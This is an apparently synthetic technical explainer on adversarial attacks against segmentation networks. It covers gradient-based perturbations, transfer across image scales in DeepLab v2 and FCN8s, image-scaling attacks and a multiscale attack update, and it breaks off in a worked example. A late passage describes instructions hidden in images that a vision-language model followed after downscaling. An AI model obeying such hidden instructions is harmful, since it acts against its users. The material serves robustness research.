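# Multiscale adversarial attacks on image segmentation networks and the failure of defences based on rescaling

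## Segmentation networks, adversarial perturbations and processing at several scales

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixel values computed to cause errors, can make most of their labels wrong while the picture looks much the same to a person. A perturbation computed for one image size tends to weaken when the image is resized, which suggested resizing as a defence that needs little computation. Multiscale attacks remove most of that protection by computing one perturbation against several sizes at once.

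Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight segmentation architectures on two standard photo datasets, Pascal VOC (internet images, 21 classes counting the background) and Cityscapes (road scenes from car-mounted cameras, 19 classes). The network they studied most closely, DeepLab v2, processes each image at three sizes, which raised the question of scale. Scale here means the resolution at which an image enters a network, as a percentage of its full size, not the brightness of its pixels.

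### From an image to a label for every pixel

An image classifier outputs one list of scores, one for each class. Segmentation needs such a list for every pixel. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, achieved this by rewriting the last layers of a classifier as convolutions, which are filters that slide across the image. The rewritten network accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of score lists. In their example, a classifier built for 227 by 227 pixel images returns a 10 by 10 grid for a 500 by 500 pixel image.

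The grid is coarse because classifiers shrink their internal maps over successive layers, commonly by a total factor of 32 in each direction. The network therefore interpolates the scores to the size of the image. A softmax function then turns the scores at each pixel into probabilities that sum to one, and the pixel takes the class with the highest probability. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still starts its explanation of segmentation with this design. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) describes how many newer networks instead predict a set of masks and a class for each mask. The result is still a class for every pixel, so the same metrics apply.

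### IoU, mIoU and the IoU ratio

The obvious score, the share of pixels labelled correctly, overstates how well a network performs whenever one class dominates. In a toy task from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the background covers 86.6% of the pixels, and small circles and squares cover the rest. A network that labelled every pixel "background" would score 86.6% without finding any of the shapes.

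Intersection over union (IoU) repairs this by scoring each class separately. With TP for the pixels correctly given the class, FP for those wrongly given it and FN for those that should have had it,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

Suppose 100 pixels of an image are road. The network labels 90 pixels as road, and 80 of them are. The overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 80 + 10 + 20 = 110, so the IoU for road is 80/110, or 72.7%. The mIoU is the mean over classes. For the lazy network in the toy task it is only 28.9%, because circles and squares each have an IoU of zero. Researchers usually add up the counts over a whole validation set before dividing, as *Growing to See* (2026) does, so the figure is not an average of per-image scores. Papers often call the mean "IoU" too.

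If an attacker perturbs the image so that the network labels 60 pixels as road and only 20 of them are, the IoU falls to 20/140, or 14.3%. Networks differ in their IoU on clean images, so Arnab and colleagues report the *IoU ratio*, which is the IoU on attacked images as a percentage of the IoU on clean ones. Here it is 14.3/72.7, or about 20%. A lower ratio means a stronger attack or a less robust network.

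The ratio can be misleading when a network performs poorly even without an attack. Arnab, Miksik and Torr list the absolute scores on Pascal VOC in their *Supplementary Material*. Under one of their attacks, SegNet, an older and weaker network, drops from 43.0 to 9.7, a ratio of 22.6%, while the VGG-based version of DeepLab v2 drops from 66.9 to 13.9, or 20.8%. SegNet is more robust by ratio, but its labels under attack are less accurate. For most of the other networks, ranking by ratio and ranking by absolute score under attack give the same order.

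### Perturbations under a per-pixel budget

Write $x$ for the clean image and $r$ for the perturbation, so that the network receives $x^{adv} = x + r$. The attacker's budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value:

$$|r_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every value } i.$$

Mathematicians call this a bound on the max-norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm, of $r$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers that rescale them to run from 0 to 1 write a budget of 8 as 8/255. Arnab and colleagues tried budgets from 0.25 to 32 and judged that the change becomes noticeable on a screen at around 8. A budget of 0.25 is so small that rounding to whole numbers usually restores the original image, and still every network they tested lost at least 9% of its clean IoU. (That result only concerns an attacker who can hand the network unrounded numbers.)

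Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes can matter if a network behaves roughly linearly. For a single weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The limit $\epsilon$ on each change stays fixed while $n$ grows with the image, and a colour image of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 input values. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions cancel on average, so the attacker needs the right sign for each value.

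The gradient supplies it. Let $f$ be the network, $y$ the true labels and $L$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step that makes the loss larger:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the derivative is with respect to the image and the weights stay fixed.

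One large step trusts the linear picture a long way from the clean image. The iterative form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The clipping moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the clean image back to that limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set the step size $\alpha$ to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives ten steps when $\epsilon = 8$. Arnab and colleagues kept these settings. A closely related attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), usually starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the clean image.

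Both formulas push away from the right answer without choosing a wrong one. The targeted form picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, $y_{ll}$, and moves towards it, hence the minus sign:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y_{ll}))\big).$$

In a segmentation network, every pixel has its own least likely class, which an attack can target. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this choice of target to produce more interesting mistakes. When there are hundreds of similar classes, an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of dog into another, while the least likely class is usually very different from a dog. Targeting it is also very effective against classifiers. At a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 25.9% with the untargeted iterative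 attack and to 0.7% with the targeted one.

On segmentation, the advantage of the targeted iterative attack is less uniform. Arnab and colleagues call it the most powerful attack in their experiments, and their results against the three-scale DeepLab v2 support this. At a perturbation budget of 8, it reduces IoU to 15.5, compared with 20.9 for the untargeted iterative attack and 39.2 for one-step FGSM. But against PSPNet, the most accurate network they tested, the untargeted iterative attack reduces IoU to 7.8, compared with 11.1 for the targeted one.

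### The loss over all pixels

A classifier makes one decision per image. A segmentation network makes one per pixel, and the attacker wants as many of them as possible to go wrong together. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, write the loss for an image of height $H$ and width $W$ as a plain average:

$$L = \frac{1}{H \times W} \sum_{i=1}^{H \times W} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)_i, y_i\big),$$

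where CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in question at pixel $i$. The gradient is therefore an average of the per-pixel gradients, and a single perturbation has to serve all of them. (The factor in front makes no difference to the attacks above, which use only signs.)

In this average, a pixel that is already misclassified has a large loss and keeps contributing to the gradient, although pushing it further does not help the attacker. Gu and colleagues therefore weight the losses of correctly classified pixels by $1-\lambda$ and those of misclassified pixels by $\lambda$. They raise $\lambda$ from zero towards one half during the attack, because pixels left out entirely tend to return to their correct labels.

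Plain attacks need many steps to get the same effect, so the 2017 experiments, which used ten, do not show the worst case. After 100 attack steps, the mIoU of a PSPNet trained to resist perturbations fell to nearly zero on Cityscapes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, uses 20 steps and finds that almost all of them fail completely at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Newer architectures have therefore not solved the basic problem, and it remains an open question whether rescaling adds any protection to networks that have very little of their own.

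### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attack uses the gradients of the network it is tested on. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and tests it on another, which is the natural choice without access to the target's weights. *FSPGD* (2025), a paper on transfer between segmentation networks, measures success by the target's mIoU on the perturbed images, with lower values meaning better transfer. The term also covers attacks between scales, such as computing a perturbation on DeepLab v2 at 50% and testing it on DeepLab v2 at 100%, even though the weights are identical.

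Iterative attacks often transfer worse than one-step attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues found for classifiers, so a strong white-box result is a poor predictor of how well the same perturbation will work on other networks.

An *adaptive* attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. If a system resizes each image at random before segmenting it, an attacker who has all the network's weights may still compute gradients as though the resizing did not exist. That attack is white-box with respect to the network but not adaptive. Arnab and colleagues insist on adaptive tests, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. By this standard, a defence should still work when attackers know about it.

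### Why networks process several scales, and how DeepLab v2 does it

An object such as a car may fill a photograph or cover only a few dozen pixels, but a network's filters always span the same number of pixels. Shrinking the image to half size lets the same filters cover twice as much of the scene in each direction, which helps with large objects and their surroundings but loses detail in small ones. *Attention to Scale* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained to assign a weight to each scale at every pixel. The weight went mostly to the full-size copy on small objects and to the half-size copy on large objects and background. Adding more scales did not always help, and on a task of labelling body parts, a quarter-size copy lowered the score by half a point.

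Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016), in *DeepLab*, built the idea into DeepLab v2 as follows.

1. Resize the image to 50% and 75% of its full size, and keep the 100% version.
2. Run the same network on each of the three. These three copies are the scale branches, and they share one set of weights.
3. Enlarge the three maps of class scores to a common resolution by bilinear interpolation.
4. Fuse them into one map, and give each pixel the class with the highest fused score.

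Let $f^{s}_{i,c}$ be the score of class $c$ at pixel $i$ in the branch for scale $s$, with $S$ branches in all. Fusion by maximum and by average are then

$$g_{i,c} = \max_{s} f^{s}_{i,c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_{i,c} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} f^{s}_{i,c}.$$

Taking the maximum score across scales and taking the average can give different labels. Suppose the branches at 50%, 75% and 100% score a pixel 4, 5 and 6 for "road" and 7, 3 and 2 for "person". The maximum is 6 for "road" and 7 for "person", so the pixel is labelled "person" because of the 50% branch alone. The averages are 5 and 4, so averaging labels it "road". DeepLab v2 uses the maximum.

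(DeepLab v2 also contains a module named atrous spatial pyramid pooling, which applies filters of several spreads, side by side, to a single internal map. That too helps with objects of different sizes, but it involves no resizing of the image, and a network can have it and still run at only one scale.)

Arnab and colleagues could not use the public Pascal VOC weights, because their training data had included the validation images, so they trained the network again. They also measured FCN8s, a fully convolutional network of the older kind. These are the clean IoUs on the validation set:

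| Network | 50% | 75% | 100% | All three, by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2 (ResNet-101) | 67.8 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | 60.8 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

Fusing the three scales of DeepLab v2 by averaging gives 73.4 on clean images, only 0.6 points more than the full-size branch alone. The *DeepLab* paper reports a larger gain, from 68.72 to 71.27, but for a version of the network without the pyramid module or extra pre-training. With identical weights, accuracy is more than five points lower at 50% scale than at 100%, which shows that the network's output depends on the size of its input.

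### Scales in training and scales at test time

The two rows of the table differ in architecture and in when multiscale processing was added. DeepLab v2 was trained with its three branches and fusion step, so its weights adapted to the combination. FCN8s was trained at one scale, and Arnab and colleagues added the other two only when running the trained network. This is usually called test-time augmentation, and it works with almost any network because it changes no weights.

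Training a network with several scales allows techniques that adding the scales afterwards does not, such as a separate loss for each scale. In *Attention to Scale*, Chen and colleagues used these losses alongside one on the fused output, which raised the score of maximum fusion over three scales from 65.15 to 67.79 on Pascal VOC. If a multiscale network resists attacks better, the cause could be its training or the combination of scales. FCN8s isolates the effect of the combination because its scales are added after training.

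Multi-scale inference is still used, mostly where accuracy matters more than speed. On ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes of indoor and outdoor scenes, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 62.6 mIoU at one scale and 63.0 when averaging predictions over sizes between 0.9 and 1.1 times the training resolution. *Can Graphs Help Vision SSMs See Better?* (2026) reports multi-scale scores 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than its single-scale scores. Some contest entries use a wider range of sizes. The *First Place Solution to the MLCAS 2025 GWFSS Challenge* (2025), for segmenting wheat plants, ran each image at six sizes from 1.0 to 3.5 times the original. In outdoor robotics, the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) attributes a gain of about 1.5 points to combining several scales with mirror images. *SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic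 Segmentation* (2026), from the same challenge, averages predictions over scales of 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, and reports that this takes roughly three times as long as a single pass.

In medical work, *DINO-MVR* (2026) applies a fixed pre-trained model at 512 and 1024 pixels, with a separate small predictor for each resolution. *MuRF* (2026) improves segmentation by combining what a fixed model extracts at several input resolutions.

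Other work removes multi-scale processing from inside the network. Kerssies and colleagues stripped a large pre-trained transformer of the usual add-on parts that produce and merge features at several resolutions, and kept nearly the same accuracy at up to four times the speed. Their network can still be run on several sizes of the same image.

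## Why a perturbation made at one resolution fails at another

Resizing an image before segmenting it also resizes any perturbation an attacker has added. The perturbation may lose detail, and the network may respond to it differently because a filter of fixed size now covers more or less of the pattern. If lost detail were the only problem, the attacker could use coarser patterns and keep using gradients from one size. But if the network's response changes, the attacker needs to know how the network behaves at the new size.

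### Resizing as a linear map

Common resizing methods compute each pixel of the new image as a weighted sum of pixels of the old one. The weights depend on positions only, never on what the picture shows, so resizing to scale $s$ is a linear map, $R_s$. For a clean image $x$ and a perturbation $r$,

$$R_s(x + r) = R_s(x) + R_s(r).$$

The network at scale $s$ therefore receives the resized clean image plus the resized perturbation, so the effect of resizing on $r$ does not depend on the image. Rounding the resized values or clipping them to the range 0 to 255 makes this slightly inexact. With averaging or bilinear interpolation, the weights are never negative and add up to one, so resizing can weaken or rearrange the perturbation but cannot make any value of $R_s(r)$ exceed the perturbation budget.

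Take a row of four pixels, a budget of 8 and a reduction to half size. The result depends on the pattern and on the method:

| Perturbation at full size | Average of each pair | Every second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0 | +8, +8 |
| +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, −8 | +8, −8 |

Averaging removes the alternating pattern and leaves the coarser one at full strength. Taking every second pixel without smoothing keeps both, but turns the alternating pattern into a constant +8, which would brighten the whole row. Starting from the second pixel instead would darken it by 8. This effect is called *aliasing*. A half-size image has too few pixels to hold such a fine alternation, so the resizing method either removes it by smoothing first or turns it into a coarser pattern that the attacker did not design.

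Real perturbations mix fine and coarse patterns. Arnab and colleagues observe that they typically look like high-frequency noise, which means that neighbouring values differ a lot. As a rough guide, if the sign at each pixel were an independent coin toss, averaging blocks of two by two pixels would halve the typical strength, from 8 to 4. A perturbation of that strength can still do serious damage if its signs are right. With a budget of 4, a white-box attack on DeepLab v2 at full size leaves only 28.8% of the network's clean IoU. Smoothing would have to remove much more than half of a perturbation to make it harmless, or something else would have to weaken the attack as well.

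### Attacks between the scales of DeepLab v2

Arnab and colleagues computed single-scale attacks on DeepLab v2 at 50%, 75% and 100% scale, then tested each perturbation at all three scales. They used Pascal VOC, a budget of 8, and two attacks: one-step FGSM and a ten-step iterative attack towards the least likely class. They repeated the experiment on FCN8s. The table gives the IoU ratios, so a figure near 100 means the attack failed.

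| Made at | Tested at | DeepLab v2, iterative | DeepLab v2, FGSM | FCN8s, iterative | FCN8s, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18.0 | 37.3 | 20.5 | 32.1 |
| 50% | 75% | 99.5 | 85.5 | 96.3 | 78.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 100.0 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| 75% | 50% | 92.0 | 70.5 | 87.3 | 53.3 |
| 75% | 75% | 17.9 | 39.7 | 17.6 | 30.9 |
| 75% | 100% | 79.0 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 96.9 | 84.8 | 96.9 | 81.0 |
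| 100% | 75% | 89.9 | 62.2 | 77.8 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 15.5 | 37.7 | 15.3 | 28.9 |

When the iterative perturbation is tested at the scale it was computed for, DeepLab v2 keeps 15.5% to 18.0% of its clean IoU. When a perturbation made at 100% is tested at 50%, the network keeps 96.9%. When one made at 50% is tested at 100%, it keeps 100.0%, so the attack has no measurable effect. Some of the damage remains between 75% and 100%, where the sizes are closer. A perturbation made at 75% reduces the full-size network's IoU by about a fifth.

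Halving the image protects DeepLab v2 from the full-size iterative perturbation better than replacing it with FCN8s would, even though halving leaves the weights unchanged and FCN8s has different layers and weights. When Arnab and colleagues tested that perturbation on FCN8s at full size, the version built on the VGG-16 classifier kept 84.9% of its clean IoU and the version built on ResNet-101 kept 80.3%, both less than DeepLab v2 kept at half size.

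One-step FGSM is weaker than the iterative attack at the scale where the perturbation is made, but it transfers better to other scales. When the perturbation is made at 75% and tested at 100%, FGSM brings the ratio down to 57.9, against 79.0 for the iterative attack. An attacker who had the right weights but the wrong scale would therefore do better with FGSM. The number of steps seems to matter more than the choice of target. In the supplementary results of Arnab and colleagues, a single step towards the least likely class gives 58.3 on the same test, while ten untargeted steps give 71.9. Each further step probably fits the perturbation more closely to one network at one image size, including quirks in the network's response that don't occur at other sizes.

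Even FGSM has little effect when the scale changes by a factor of two, with a ratio of 93.6 from 50% to 100% and 84.8 from 100% to 50%. Arnab and colleagues found that FGSM also transferred very poorly between these two scales with other budgets.

### Lost detail or a different response

Arnab and colleagues attribute the failures to convolutional networks not being *scale invariant*, meaning that their internal activations change considerably when the input changes size. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so it responds in the same way when a pattern moves sideways, but its response can change when the pattern grows or shrinks.

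Rescaling can make a perturbation ineffective even when no detail is lost. For example, a filter with the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 responds to the perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 with 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32, the largest response possible when each value is limited to a magnitude of 8. Repeating each value doubles the size of the perturbation, so that it starts +8, +8, −8, −8. This keeps every magnitude at 8 and removes no detail, but the filter now gives 8 − 8 − 8 + 8 = 0, and it gives zero at every other position as well.

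A real network has many filters, and some react to the enlarged pattern, but the attacker chose the perturbation's signs to suit the network's response at the original size. If those signs match the gradient at the new size no better than chance, the perturbation does little more harm than random noise.

A perturbation can fail at another resolution even when the network recognises objects of different sizes well. On clean images, DeepLab v2 is only modestly less accurate at half size. Networks can learn to label both near and far cars because photographs show both, but ordinary training does not teach them to respond consistently to an attacker's noise at different sizes, because the photographs do not contain it.

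The transfer from 50% to 100% is the best evidence that the changed response matters, because enlarging a perturbation need not destroy any detail. In all four columns of results, perturbations made at 50% do worse at 75% and 100% than perturbations made at those resolutions do at 50%. If lost detail were the main cause, shrinking a perturbation should weaken it more than enlarging it does. This happens only between 75% and 100%, so lost detail may still be a partial cause.

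Arnab, Miksik and Torr do not specify in their paper how a perturbation made at 50% reaches the full-size image. Their instructions in *adversarial attacks*, the repository for a revised version of their code, explain which inputs and outputs a network file needs but do not cover scales or resizing. An attacker could shrink the image, compute a perturbation for the small copy and enlarge the result. The resizing could also be a layer inside the network, in which case the gradient runs back through that layer to the full-size pixels.

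If the resizing is a layer, the outcome depends on how the layer samples the image. One published network file for a DeepLab-style model, the University of Waterloo's *test val.prototxt*, takes a 513-pixel input and shrinks it inside the network to roughly half and three-quarters of its size, with no blurring layer beforehand. (Other researchers wrote this file, so it may differ from the one used in the attacks.) It uses a layer type called Interp. The open-source computer vision library OpenCV has a version of this layer based on DeepLab's public code, and OpenCV's *custom_layers.hpp* gives the formula. The layer interpolates between neighbouring pixels at sampling points that lie a fixed step apart:

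$$\text{step} = \frac{n_{\text{in}} - 1}{n_{\text{out}} - 1},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of pixels along one side before and after resizing.

If 513 pixels become 257, the step is 512/256, or 2. Every sampling point then falls directly on a pixel, so the layer keeps every second pixel in each direction without interpolating, as in the unsmoothed sampling of the four-pixel example. If 513 pixels become 385, the step is 4/3, and every pixel of the full-size image contributes to the smaller one.

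If the attacked network resized images this way, the layer would keep about a quarter of the values in a perturbation made at 100%, each at full strength, and drop the rest. The half-size branch would receive an aliased version of the pattern, with signs chosen for a different image size. Smoothing could not then explain the ratio of 96.9, because none would have occurred.

In the opposite direction, about three-quarters of the full-size pixels would have no influence on the half-size branch. Their gradient would be zero, so the attack would leave them unchanged and perturb only a grid of isolated pixels. This could be a simpler explanation for why the perturbation fails at 100%.

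Sparse dots alone probably cannot account for a ratio of 100.0, though. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing a quarter of the values by 8 moves a weighted sum about as far as changing all of them by 2, if the signs are right. A white-box attack with a budget of 2 leaves full-size DeepLab v2 with 54.0% of its clean IoU. To explain the ratio, the dots would therefore also need poorly chosen signs. Whichever way the perturbation reached full size, the network's changed response is still the likelier reason for most of the failure.

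Removing fine patterns from the attacked image and running the network at the original size would isolate the effect of lost detail. The closest experiment by Arnab and colleagues applies Gaussian blur of random strength before segmentation. Under the targeted iterative attack, this raised the IoU of the three-scale DeepLab v2 from 15.5 to 43.5, still far below its clean score. Random changes to the colour values raised it to 33.5 without smoothing away any detail. Removing fine detail therefore weakens a perturbation, but so do changes that leave the detail in place. The comparison with resizing is loose, since the attacker had used all three scales and some of the random blurs were very mild. The gains also mostly vanished once Arnab and colleagues accounted for these transformations when computing the attack.

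Attacks on physical objects show the same dependence on size. Arnab and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who photographed road signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, computed attacks from the photographs and printed the altered signs. When tested at both distances, each printed sign fooled an object detector only at the distance from which its original photograph was taken. Moving a camera away from a sign shrinks the sign in the image, much as resizing does, although printing, lighting and focus also affect the result.

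### FCN8s and the effect of multiscale training

Multiscale training could have made DeepLab v2 respond differently to each image size. If so, the failure of perturbations to transfer between scales would be peculiar to networks trained this way. FCN8s provides a control because Arnab and colleagues trained it only at full size.

The results for FCN8s and DeepLab v2 barely differ across the widest gap in resolution. An iterative perturbation made at 100% resolution and tested at 50% leaves FCN8s with 96.9% of its clean IoU, the same as DeepLab v2. One made at 50% and tested at 100% leaves FCN8s with 98.2%. At the attacked scale, the figure is between 15.3% and 20.5%. The effect therefore does not require multiscale training. The control cannot rule out lost detail as the cause, because the images for FCN8s were also resized.

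Perturbations carry over between neighbouring scales better on FCN8s than on DeepLab v2. When the iterative attack makes a perturbation at 75% scale and it is applied at 100%, it brings FCN8s down to 58.6, compared with 79.0 for DeepLab v2. Multiscale training might have made DeepLab v2 somewhat harder to attack from a neighbouring scale. But the FCN8s in this experiment is built on VGG-16 and DeepLab v2 on ResNet-101, and their layers differ in other ways, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

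Both networks are convolutional and date from before 2018. Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, which cut an image into patches with a fixed number of pixels. Enlarging the image changes what each patch contains, so their response to a perturbation should probably depend on image size too, but these experiments do not test that.

### Images whose content changes when they shrink

Aliasing also makes possible an attack that does not need the network's gradients. In an *image-scaling attack*, the attacker hides one picture inside another, so that a person sees the outer picture at full size but the network receives the hidden one after downscaling. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) sets out three conditions for such an image: it must shrink to the attacker's chosen picture, look meaningful to a person at full size, and differ in meaning from the picture it shrinks to. According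 to *Decamouflage* (2020), Xiao and colleagues then demonstrated a practical attack on the scaling functions of widely used deep learning frameworks. *Decamouflage* illustrates the attack with an image that looks like a sheep to people but becomes a wolf when it is downscaled for the classifier.

With $S$ for the visible source image, $T$ for the small hidden target and $\Delta$ for the attacker's changes, the attack image is $A = S + \Delta$. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two goals, which in the notation used above are

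$$R_s(S + \Delta) \approx T \qquad \text{and} \qquad S + \Delta \approx S.$$

An image can change completely for the network and hardly at all for a person when the resizing method ignores most of its pixels. The clearest example is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one existing pixel for each new one. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates how this method builds the small image from only a few of the original pixels, so that a picture of a dog can turn into one of a cat.

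When nearest-neighbour scaling reduces an image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, it keeps one pixel in 64. An attacker can overwrite those pixels with a hidden picture and leave the other 98.4% of the image unchanged, so the scaled image shows only that picture. At full size, the altered pixels look like a faint regular grain, which the attacker can hide by choosing a source image with a suitable texture.

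Image-scaling attacks exceed the per-pixel limit on ordinary adversarial perturbations by making very large changes to a small number of pixels. If no pixel may change by more than 8, no pixel of the resized image can change by more than 8 either, at least with resizing methods whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Under that limit, a picture of a dog would still be recognisable as a dog after resizing.

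*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* cites a detailed analysis of the cause by Quiring and colleagues. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attacks work because scaling algorithms do not process all pixels equally. The remedy is a method that processes them equally, such as *area scaling*, which averages all the pixels that a new pixel replaces. In the reduction from 512 to 64 pixels, each new pixel is then the mean of a block of 64. Changing one pixel in the block by the maximum of 255 changes the new pixel by only about 4. To change the new pixel by 100, the attacker has to change the average brightness of the whole block by 100, which a person would notice at full size.

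Area scaling has a much smaller effect on perturbations computed from a network's gradients. It removes their finest patterns but leaves the coarser pattern +8, +8, −8, −8 at full strength, and the network remains sensitive to coarse patterns. An attacker who knows that a system smooths its images can use these patterns instead.

Preventing an attack does not reveal that anyone attempted it, which matters when the attacker has tampered with training data. Image-scaling attacks are well suited to such tampering because the manipulation appears only after downscaling, so a person who checks the full-size images sees nothing wrong. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes one detection method, which shrinks a suspicious image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph loses only some sharpness in this process,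 while an attack image ends up showing something different.

Newer work applies the idea to models that take both images and text, where the hidden content can be a written instruction. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) hid instructions that a viewer could not see in the full-size image but that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed after downscaling. Their program repeatedly adjusted each image according to the model's responses. It succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across several scaling factors, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks without this adjustment.

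*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. Each model under test describes an image at 512 by 512 pixels and again after reduction to 64 by 64. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads only the descriptions and judges whether they contain the hidden content. The attack counts as successful if the content appears only in the description of the smaller image. Because the test relies on model descriptions, a person might still notice the content at full size.

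That experiment shrinks the images with a Lanczos filter, which computes each new pixel from many old ones. Some software widens the filter to match the reduction, so that every old pixel contributes. With such a filter, aliasing is unlikely to explain the result. The hidden content would have to be coarse structure already present in the large image, which affects the model's output only once the surrounding detail is gone. Good smoothing therefore keeps resizing from creating false content, but does not ensure that a model responds to the same content in the same way at every size.

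## How a multiscale attack computes one perturbation for several resolutions

A full-size perturbation fails at half size mainly because its signs are poorly suited to how the network responds at that size. An attacker who has the network's weights can find suitable signs by also running the network at half size and computing a gradient there. A multiscale attack computes a gradient at each target size, carries each one back to the pixels of the full-size image, and combines them into one step. The result is a single perturbation of the full-size image, within the same per-pixel budget as in a single-scale attack.

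### One step of the attack

Let $x_t$ be the attacked image after $t$ steps, with $R_s$ again standing for resizing to scale $s$. In each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Resize the current image to each scale, which gives the copies $z_s = R_s(x_t)$.
2. Run the network on each copy and compute the loss $L_s$ over its pixels.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the resized copy.
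4. Carry each gradient back to the full-size pixels by multiplying it by $R_s^{\top}$, the transpose of the resizing map.
5. Add up the results, with a weight $w_s$ for each scale.
6. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of this sum.
7. Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, and to the range 0 to 255.

In one line, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_s w_s \, R_s^{\top} \, \nabla_{z_s} L_s(f(z_s), y)\Big)\Big).$$

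If the only scale is 100%, resizing changes nothing and the formula reduces to the ordinary iterative attack. The targeted version replaces $y$ with the target labels and the plus sign with a minus.

Step 4 follows from the chain rule. A change of 1 in a full-size pixel changes each resized pixel by the corresponding resizing weight, and the transpose uses the same weights to carry the gradient back to the full-size pixels. If resizing averages pairs of pixels, both weights are ½, and a gradient of −4 on the average becomes −2 on each pixel. If resizing keeps every second pixel, the kept pixel gets −4 and its neighbour gets 0. The attacker has to use the same resizing method as the target system, or some of the gradient will be assigned to the wrong pixels. When the resizing is a layer in the network, deep learning software does step 4 automatically.

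The loss in step 2 needs labels and class scores at the same resolution. When Chen and colleagues train their network with a separate loss for each scale, they shrink the label maps to match each branch. An attacker can do the same, or enlarge the scores to match the full-size labels.

Step 7 clips only the full-size image. The smaller copies don't need separate clipping because averaging and bilinear interpolation keep them within the budget. A step size of 1 keeps whole-number pixel values whole, so the attacker can save the image without losing part of the perturbation to rounding.

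Each step takes one forward and one backward pass per scale, so an attack at scales of 50%, 75% and 100% needs three times as many passes as a single-scale attack. The computation less than doubles, however, because a convolutional network's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The total is about 0.25 + 0.56 + 1 = 1.81 times that of attacking at full size alone. Chen and colleagues give a similar figure for training, which took twice as long with several scales as with one. Memory use need not grow, because the attacker can process the scales one after another and keep only the running sum of their gradients.

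*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar update against image classifiers. The attack smooths the current image and makes three smaller copies, one with half the rows, one with half the columns and one with half of both. It then repeats this on the third copy, which gives seven images including the original. It averages the seven gradients, adds the result to a decaying sum of earlier gradients (momentum) and takes a signed step. Ten steps require 70 gradient computations instead of 10.

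However, Guo and colleagues enlarge every copy to the original size before it enters the network, so the smaller copies take no less computation and objects cover about as many pixels as in the original. This prepares a perturbation for the loss of fine detail, but not for filters that cover twice as much of the scene. If the target runs at 50% scale, the attacker should run the network at 50% too.

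### A worked example with four pixels

In a simple example, the image is a row of four pixels in two pairs, and the perturbation has a budget of 8. The network runs at full size and at half size, where each pixel is the average of a pair. The full-size gradients are (1, −3) for the first pair and (2, −2) for the second, and the half-size gradients are −4 and +1 for the two averages. If the network is roughly linear, the loss at either size increases by about the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change.

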